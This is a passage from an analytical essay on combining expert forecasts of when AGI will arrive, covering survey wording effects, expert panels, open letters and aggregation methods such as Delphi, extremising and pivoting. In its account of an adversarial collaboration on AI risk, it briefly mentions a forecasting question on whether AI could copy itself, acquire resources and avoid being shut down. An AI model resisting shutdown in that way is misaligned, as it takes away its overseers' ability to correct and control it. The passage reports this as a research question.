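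Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would happen, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest jobs to automate may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task". Also, only the people asked about high-level machine intelligence were instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

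Whatever the cause, the gap between answers to the two questions is an example of shared error, because everyone who answers a question reads the same words. The margin of error around the average forecast shrank between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues note that this was because the number of respondents nearly quadrupled, not because researchers had come to agree. Anyone who saw the results of only one question would have had a precise-looking date and no sign of a problem.

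The question format also affected the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely, the median was 20 years, or 2043. When others were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, the median was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years, or 2063.

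Another result helps somewhat in choosing between the two questions. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the way is no harder, which people dispute.

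Changes between surveys are probably more trustworthy than the forecast dates. If the wording adds the same error each time, subtracting one date from another cancels it. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. But ChatGPT launched between the first two of these surveys and presumably changed many minds at once. The same respondents hardly changed their nearer-term forecasts, moving the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, one year earlier on average.

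### Turning answers into a single date

Each person in the survey gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve through them to get a complete forecast. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year when the average reached 50%.

The choice between mean and median matters when opinions are lopsided. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. In the 2023 data, the median probability starts below the mean and later rises above it, so the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski prefers the median. He also pools the two questions because, he argues, publishing two answers lets people quote whichever they like. He found that the press and others had quoted the earlier date far more often.

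| How the answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation puts full automation at 2110 instead of the published 2116, a trivial difference here. It matters more that the average probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents gave very low probabilities even for the distant future.

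The move from 2047 to 2073 reflects both the use of the median and the pooling of the questions. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the median, which he chose mainly for convenience. He also fitted more flexible curves, which made little difference. Pooling is sensible if one question produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late. If both produce dates that are too late, the pooled date is worse than the earlier of the two.

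His more useful recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. The middle half gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many answers were near 0% and many were near 100%, so an average describes an opinion that few respondents hold.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, whereas AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so LEAP can track whether individuals change their minds. Its experts are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Because the institute chose the experts, their median is the opinion of a selected group and not of a whole profession.

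The institute has found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast account for about half of the variation each. The two parts add up as

total variance = average variance within an expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

Suppose half of the experts centre their forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast and the variance between the forecasts' centres are then both 100, so the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years. Reporting only the median of 2050 leaves out both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement. The combined standard deviation is a fair guide to the chance of error only if the experts have allowed for mistakes they might all be making.

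The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. One question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would judge such a system to exist before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

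The condition is easy to lose when people quote the dates. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances, at least roughly, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person:

| By | Experts' chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is later than AI Impacts' 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, even though that target is harder because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The panel's question does require a product on sale, but the difference probably has more to do with who answered and how the question was asked than with any identifiable disagreement about AI.

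Answers to another question in the same survey are hard to reconcile with these figures. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which roughly match transformative AI. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both could be right if AI can transform society without meeting such a demanding definition of AGI. Comparing a mean with a median may also explain part of the difference, because a few very high answers raise only the mean.

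Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers as experts on this scale. They had moved towards the experts since the summer of 2025, though both groups had watched the same nine months of progress in that time. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the two groups stayed far apart on the long-term risks.

The panel may still be underestimating short-term progress. Experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

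### Forecasting what the panel will say

The panel's AGI question is settled by whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. This gets around the lack of a test for AGI that everyone accepts, but it means that members have to forecast one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks most colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it, should answer 2045. Someone who thinks colleagues will say AGI exists too early should give a year earlier than their own estimate. The question also runs to 2100, and by then almost all of the panelists would have to be new.

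When a panel's judgment resolves a forecasting question, an error shared by the panelists can stay hidden even after the question resolves. If most panelists are too slow to recognise AGI, a forecaster who correctly predicts their delay gets a perfect score and beats one who names the year AGI actually arrived. The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists has the same weakness, though it relies on one person instead of a panel.

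In 2025 the institute misdescribed the results of a similar question. It had asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched each of three scenarios. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, instead said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. After a reader pointed out the error, the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario.

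An expert whose average estimate is that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" may see anywhere from a 0% to a 46% chance that at least half of them will. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% will choose it, and so see no chance that half will. Another might see a 46% chance that exactly half will choose it and otherwise expect nobody to, which also averages 23%. Even if the whole panel chose "rapid", that would not show that AI had cured cancer, because a scenario can be the closest of three without being accurate.

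### Signatures on joint statements

Open letters and jointly written papers can have far more names than a panel has members, but they give much less information about what each person believes. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A signature shows that someone thought the risk high enough to deserve this priority, but not how high they thought it was.

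People who signed the statement may disagree widely about the risk. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that in the December 2024 survey a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Yet a researcher at 1% and another at 25% could both sign the statement without contradiction, since even a 1% chance of extinction is arguably a global priority.

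Another reason not to count signatories as separate estimates is that they all endorse words somebody else drafted, usually after seeing who had already signed. Organisers choose wording that many people can accept, and the list of signatories doesn't show how many people disagreed, whereas surveys at least report how many people they invited. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That would be a majority if 2,000 employees had considered signing it, but only 2% if 55,000 had.

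The 2024 AI Impacts survey asked researchers what speed of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Organisers of a joint letter could gather a long list of signatories from either the "faster" or the "slower" group, and its length would depend mostly on how hard they worked to collect names.

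Signatures are much better evidence against the claim that nobody holds a view. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about an existential risk from it. A few hundred sincere signatures are enough to refute that, however the organisers found the signatories. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to help people voice concerns they found difficult to raise. If fear of looking foolish had kept them quiet, their earlier silence was weak evidence that they were unconcerned.

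Letters from company employees can also include the views of people whom the AI Impacts surveys probably miss. If employees ask for something that could hurt their employer's business, they are acting against their own financial interests, so their signatures are harder to dismiss than a chief executive's optimistic forecast. The signatures are still mainly evidence of what employees want companies or governments to do. Someone might want slower development because they expect AGI in three years, or because they think present systems are already badly secured.

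Unlike a letter, a jointly written paper contains an argument that readers can check. In September 2026, 22 authors published one on an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement. Each co-author may have caught mistakes, which makes the argument more trustworthy than if one person had written it. But people who reject a paper's thesis seldom co-author it, and co-authors have to agree on shared wording. So it would be wrong to count the paper as 22 forecasts, and most of its weight should come from the quality of its argument.

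The 2023 survey asked researchers individually about an argument of this kind: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate was 20% for the chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 10% for the chance of AI vastly better than humans at every profession in that time. The questions differ, so these answers may be consistent, but someone could cite one number to report that researchers took the idea seriously or another to report that they doubted it.

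The answers also date from a time when the argument's starting point was further off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues from public evidence that leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research, including most of the coding, to AI. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour.

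## Ways of eliciting and combining dependent opinions

Surveys usually ask each expert for one number, which doesn't show how much of the opinion came from other people. The organiser of a panel can collect opinions in ways that keep them more independent, and combine them in ways that allow for what the experts have in common. Researchers tested most of these methods on questions whose answers they already knew or would soon learn. Some of the methods can't work without such answers, which seriously limits their use in forecasting when AGI will arrive.

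### Private estimates and independent impressions

The easiest precaution is to have everyone write down a forecast before the group talks. Otherwise the discussion may never bring out what only one person knows. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe how groups tend to focus on information that all their members already have. Suppose four people know the same two reasons to expect AGI late, and each also knows a different reason to expect it early. Together they have four reasons for an early date and two for a late one, but each person starts with two reasons for a late date and only one for an early date. If they talk mainly about the reasons they share, they will probably settle on a late date.

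Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a similar problem on Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. Users who viewed more public information before forecasting gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less so. When the researchers restricted what randomly selected users could see, the average improved.

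Collecting estimates privately doesn't remove errors that people bring with them. Kahneman's colleagues separately wrote down how long they thought their textbook would take, and all of their estimates were far too low. AI forecasters have also been reading one another for years, so even a forecast made alone may reflect other people's opinions. One remedy is to ask each forecaster for two numbers, one giving their independent impression and the other their final view after taking other people's opinions into account.

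Suppose five people's independent impressions of when AGI will arrive are 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2065, with an average of 2050. Because the first person is famous, the other four each move halfway towards 2035. The average of the final views is then 2042.5, because the famous person's opinion has 60% of the weight instead of 20%. Each person may be sensible to rely on their final view, but someone combining the five opinions should use the independent impressions. This method doesn't require questions with known answers, so it suits questions about AGI. But it depends on people being able to tell which of their beliefs came from others, and many can't.

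### The Delphi method

Delphi lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser usually reports the median and the range. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds more easily and are less able to defer to the most senior person.

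In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final range included the right number. The narrower range is not evidence that the answers became more accurate, and the same was true when students in Zurich saw one another's guesses.

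In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi that could be checked. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. In many of these studies, students answered factual questions, so they are weak evidence about experts forecasting decades ahead. Delphi can be used for such forecasts, but the organiser should keep the first-round answers, because they are the closest the process comes to independent opinions.

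### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and to agree on evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

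The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
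|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Chance of AI that surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

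Even the small movement between the groups owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, and another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. For the most promising ones, each person gave the probability of the event and their estimate of the long-term risk if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, leaving about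 95% of the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups were partly disagreeing about reference classes, which may be why learning more facts about AI did so little to resolve their disagreements.

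The project is moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. It is much weaker evidence about how a typical expert would respond, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that peers who changed their minds had learned something. The result still suggests that opinions within each group depend on one another.

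### Three ways to take an average

An organiser usually combines forecasts by taking the mean, the median or the average of the log-odds. To average the log-odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose five people give AGI a 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70% chance of arriving by some date. The first row of the table shows the results, and the other rows show how they change when one person gives a more extreme answer.

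| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 70% | 26.2% | 20% | 16.3% |
| Lowest changed to 0.01% | 26.0% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Highest changed to 99% | 32.0% | 20% | 29.2% |

Lowering one person's forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the mean, but it cuts the combined probability by more than half when log-odds are averaged. That larger drop is reasonable if the person has strong evidence against AGI, but not if they think of both numbers as "almost impossible". Neither change affects the median. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier theory as favouring averages of probabilities when the experts' information is redundant, and averages of log-odds when their sources are independent.

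All of these averages can be calculated without knowing the right answer, but they depend on whom the organiser invited. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%. The median of all 22 people was therefore 2.2%, while the mean was about 12%. If the institute had invited twice as many concerned people as sceptics, with the same averages in each group, the mean would have been 16%.

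### Extremising

Averaging can't produce a forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts, even when the right answer lies there. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two doctors who each think a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. One has seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. A doctor who saw both results would be more than 90% confident, but any average of the two forecasts is 90%. Satopää proves that when forecasters use different information accurately, an average that always falls strictly between differing forecasts can't make full use of that information in practice.

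Extremising corrects this by pushing the combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula is

combined log-odds = *a* × average log-odds

where *a* is greater than 1. If the patient had a 50% chance of being healthy before the tests, and the results are conditionally independent, each test has a likelihood ratio of 9. The combined odds are then 81 to 1, or 98.8%, which corresponds to an *a* of 2. If both doctors had read the same scan, *a* should be 1 and the answer should stay at 90%. Extremising would then put the chance of illness at 1 in 82 when it was really 1 in 10.

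For cases in between, *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) suggests guessing what proportion of the evidence is independent and mixing the two answers accordingly. If half of the doctors' evidence is independent, the result is 94.4%, halfway between 90% and 98.8%. This method came close to the exact calculations for an imaginary game in which two experts draw conclusions from jars with some marbles in common. With real experts, the amount of shared evidence has to be guessed, unlike the number of shared marbles in the game, which is known.

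Extremising away from 50% also assumes that 50% was the right starting point. Suppose base rates give AGI a 3% chance within ten years, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 10%. Each therefore has evidence for AGI with a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. By Weatherson's general formula, the combined probability is 29%. The standard formula with an *a* of 2 gives 1.2%, because it treats both forecasts as evidence against AGI. Someone combining forecasts of an unlikely event should extremise away from the base rate, but people disagree about the base rate for AGI.

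*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports on a related adjustment, recalibration, in a forecasting tournament. Prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts, but team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and recalibrated the result. The gain came from all three steps together, so it doesn't show how much recalibration contributed. The tournament also had plenty of resolved questions from which to learn the right adjustment, whereas AGI forecasting has none. AGI forecasters also share so many sources that an *a* much above 1 is hard to justify. An *a* of 2 would lower the 16.3% from the five forecasts to 3.7% without any new evidence.

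### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Another approach is to ask people what they think others will say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outvoted. The researchers therefore ask each person for an answer and for the share of people they expect to say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

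To see why this might work, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these figures but not which case they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote average between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%. This is less than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one.

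Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art questions show the problem of shared information most clearly. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price and the vote counts that knowledge repeatedly. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a high enough price category, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

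Prelec and colleagues point out that the method works without a verifiable answer, though it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. It also selects an option rather than giving a probability. A greater difficulty with AGI is that the method requires people to know roughly what others think. Suppose 35% of a panel expect AGI by 2035. If the members predict that this share is 25%, the method's answer is "yes", but if they predict 45%, it is "no". People who mostly talk to colleagues who share their view may overestimate how common it is, which would bias the method against it.

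### Pivoting

Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* uses a similar pair of questions for numerical forecasts. Each person gives a forecast and guesses the average of everyone else's. If people share much of their information, the shared information influences the average forecast too much. It influences the guesses about others even more, because nobody knows other people's private information. The correction therefore moves the average forecast further away from the average guess.

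In the version of the model with a large group, let *S* be the date suggested by the shared information and *T* the date suggested by everyone's information together. Some people have private information and others have none. Let *q* be the proportion who have it, multiplied by the weight they give it. Then

average forecast: F = S + q(T − S)

average guess about others: G = S + q²(T − S)

Solving for *T* gives

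T = F + (F − G)/q

The organiser doesn't know *q*. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the smallest possible correction to F, giving F + (F − G). In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) doubles the correction, giving F + 2(F − G), and proves that in this model no larger multiple of F − G is guaranteed to do at least as well as the simple average. The next table shows an example with *S* at 2060 and *T* at 2044.

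| *q* | Average forecast | Average guess about others | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2056 | 2059 | 2053 | 2050 |
| 0.50 | 2052 | 2056 | 2048 | 2044 |
| 0.75 | 2048 | 2051 | 2045 | 2042 |

Rilling tested these methods on data from twelve experiments. The neutral pivot had a smaller error than the simple average in all of them, and the smallest error of any method in eight. It reduced the typical error by 9% for estimates of the calories in pictured food and by 25% for the easiest general-knowledge questions. But only the two sets of basketball predictions concerned future events, and the neutral pivot reduced their error by 3% and less than 1%. Palley and Soll found that, when people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads, the minimal pivot helped least when the true figure was close to 0% or 100%. It may therefore do little to improve forecasts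 of unlikely events.

Pivoting doesn't require a known answer, and the institute's 2022 tournament already asked people to predict one another's answers. Pivoting's main weakness for AI forecasting is that it assumes private information differs from person to person. If half of a panel has read the same unpublished report, the correction moves the average towards the report's conclusion, including any mistakes in it. Rilling's proof doesn't cover this case. In an experiment where all the better-informed people had seen the same extra coin tosses, the neutral pivot reduced the error by 8%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

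### What further questions can recover

Frongillo and colleagues asked how much an organiser could learn in principle from extra questions. In their simplest example, each person has seen one piece of shared evidence and one piece of their own. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara start from an agreed date of 2050, and a report they have all read moves each of them six years earlier, to 2044. Ann's own evidence then moves her three years earlier, Bob's moves him two years later and Cara's moves her four years earlier, so they forecast 2041, 2046 and 2040.

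The organiser can't tell from these dates how much information the three share. But if the organiser asks Ann to predict Bob's forecast, she says 2044, because she knows about the report but not whether Bob's own evidence suggests an earlier or later date. The organiser can then subtract 2044 from each forecast to find the private contributions of −3, +2 and −4 years. Adding all three to 2044 counts the report only once and gives 2039, whereas the simple average of the forecasts is about 2042.

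Real overlaps are more complicated, since Ann and Bob may share one source and Bob and Cara another. Frongillo and colleagues prove that a single well-chosen question to each expert is still enough to recover everything. If the organiser can ask only *d* questions in total across *n* experts, the best they can guarantee is to lose no more than 1 − d/n of the possible improvement. With ten experts and five questions, they would lose at most half.

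These results are theorems rather than experimental findings. They assume that pieces of evidence simply add up and that every expert knows how informative all the sources are, including those they haven't seen. Some of the questions also require experts to reason about what other experts believe about one another. The proposed payments for honest answers are also hard to use for AGI forecasts, because the organiser can pay Ann for predicting Bob's answer as soon as he gives it, but can't pay Bob for his own forecast until AGI arrives.

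### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, so that the true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, and so on. The organiser calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did, then multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are to get a score. Experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight, and the others are weighted by their scores.

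The main evidence in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) comes from 62 studies. Researchers repeatedly set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the studies, and their score was typically about two and a half times as high. This score is the method's own and rewards calibration and narrow ranges rather than closeness to the truth, but Cooke says the advantage in accuracy was comparable.

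Earlier checks were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this method is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. He is right, but this also shows how unstable the weights can be. In one study with eight experts and 23 questions, removing a single question could lower an expert's weight from 77% to 41% or raise it to 100%.

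Short tests are especially unreliable. With five questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 24% chance of scoring better on calibration than a perfectly calibrated expert. With ten questions, the chance is 14%.

Cooke designed the method for cases where the real question won't resolve in time, so it can be applied to AGI by testing experts on resolved questions about AI. But it's hard to know whether success on those questions carries over to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the combined risk estimate little. The scores also don't account for dependence. If the two best-scoring experts rely on the same chart, the method gives both a large weight.

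### Grouping opinions by source

A forecaster can start to deal with shared sources by listing each person's main grounds, such as a dataset, a model, a historical comparison or another person's forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is a good source for such a list. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast interviews about AI risk, makes a finer division by separating each side's definitions, factual claims, claims about causes and moral premises. If two people use the same data but disagree about what causes the trend, their opinions are only partly dependent.

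The forecaster then groups people with the same grounds, averages the forecasts within each group, and averages the groups. AISI's comparison figure, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic would go in one group for their four-month doubling time, since all three relied on METR. In an invented example, ten people estimate the chance of AGI by 2035:

| Main grounds | People | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
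| Growth in METR's time horizons | 6 | 50% |
| Slow adoption of past technologies | 3 | 10% |
| Base rate for ambitious research goals | 1 | 5% |

Weighting every person equally gives 33.5%, while weighting every group equally gives about 22%. Equal group weights give the large group too little weight if its members have checked the evidence for themselves. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within groups and none between groups, weighting each group by its effective number of experts gives 25%.

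The grouping is a matter of judgement. Someone might combine the last two groups because both rely on past cases, and equal weights would then give 29%. Someone else might split the first group. If two of its members rely mainly on their own work with AI agents and also average 50%, putting them in a separate group also gives 29%. The method does not require a known answer, so it can be used on any question, but this also means that there is no known answer against which to check the choice of groups.

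Giving groups equal weight also gives too much weight to eccentric views, since one person with a bizarre theory would count as much as six who rely on good measurements. The forecaster therefore has to judge how good each group's reasons are, too. Two groups that predict the same date deserve less combined weight if each thinks the other's reasons are wrong, because at least one of them must be mistaken about the reasons, even if both are right about the date.

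Someone who knows the forecasts could group the opinions to produce a preferred answer, much as people choose reference classes. It is safer to have two people group the opinions separately, seeing the reasons but not the forecasts. If their groupings give 22% and 29%, the forecaster should report both.

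## Combining base rates, models and other people's forecasts

A forecaster who has gathered expert opinions usually has other evidence too, such as a base rate, a trend or the output of a model. Averaging the opinions with this evidence often counts base rates and trends twice, because the experts have already used them.

### When the experts have already used the base rate

Suppose a base rate gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving by some date (odds of about 1 to 28) and a panel of experts gives it 20% (1 to 4). If the experts started from the same base rate, their other evidence multiplied the odds by about seven, so someone with no further evidence should accept their 20%. Averaging the two figures gives 11.7%, as if the experts' other evidence had multiplied the odds by less than four.

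If the experts ignored the base rate and started from even odds, their 20% implies evidence against AGI, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Combining that evidence with the base rate gives 0.9%. The right answer could therefore be 20% or 0.9%, depending on which starting point the experts used, and they seldom state it.

Clemen studied opinions that overlap in this way in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). A simple version of the problem has an exact solution. Suppose Nora estimates a date by averaging n₁ equally informative observations, Karl averages n₂, and *m* of the observations are the same. The variances of their errors are proportional to 1/n₁ and 1/n₂, and the covariance to m/(n₁n₂). Putting these into the formula for the most accurate weighted average gives Nora a weight of

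(n₁ − m) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2m)

and Karl the rest. Each person's weight is proportional to the number of observations that only they have seen. If Nora has eight, Karl has twelve and six are the same, Nora's weight is 25%, although she made 40% of the observations if the shared ones count twice. If Karl has seen everything that Nora has, her weight is zero, however good her observations are. A base rate is in Nora's position when the experts have already used it.

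*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) argues that forecasts often differ more because people know different things, or think differently, than because of random error. If so, the gap between a base rate and a panel's forecast probably reflects something the panel knows, and averaging the two discards part of that knowledge. But experts can know a base rate without using it. Seymour Fox knew how long other textbook teams had taken, but he ignored this in his own forecast. The base rate then deserves some weight even though the expert already knew it.

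### How far to defer

Anyone with an opinion about AGI also has to decide how far to move it towards other people's. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, takes an extreme position in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that in nearly every case you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of a single epistemic peer, meaning someone equally reliable on the question.

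In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. They are equally reliable and have told each other all their reasons. Oliver, who knows nothing else about the tree, should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, because the right level of confidence can't depend on who is asking. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing to him, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% was already based on them.

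Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives what is probably the best argument for this. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and start out thinking they are equally good at it. Whenever they disagree, the first is 70% confident of being right. After 20 disagreements, the first should be about 95% sure of having been right more often than the second, and so should conclude that they are the better judge, without having learned who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd, and it is hard to see how a list of disagreements could be evidence of skill.

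His rule is more flexible than always splitting the difference. Under it, people should trust themselves as much as they would have before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you may favour your own answer on a hot day.

The rule seems to require people to give up their opinions on nearly everything controversial. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as peers on such questions. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls and rights, so each has reasons to think the other less likely to be right. This reply avoids the absurd result but makes the rule much less useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive. People who disagree about the date tend to disagree about whether trends will last and whether test scores measure anything important. Each could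 follow Elga's rule while deferring only to people who already agree with them on most of these questions and probably share their errors.

Lewis argues that people should find the relevant experts, adopt their view if those experts agree with each other, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. But it can be hard to tell who the relevant experts are. He gives the example of astronomers who judged space travel impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists on the acceleration it would need, but knew little about whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. Forecasting AGI has the same difficulty, because AI researchers, economists and superforecasters each know about a different part of the question. For such cases, Lewis suggests a milder approach, in which people work out for themselves how the considerations fit together but defer to experts on how much each one matters.

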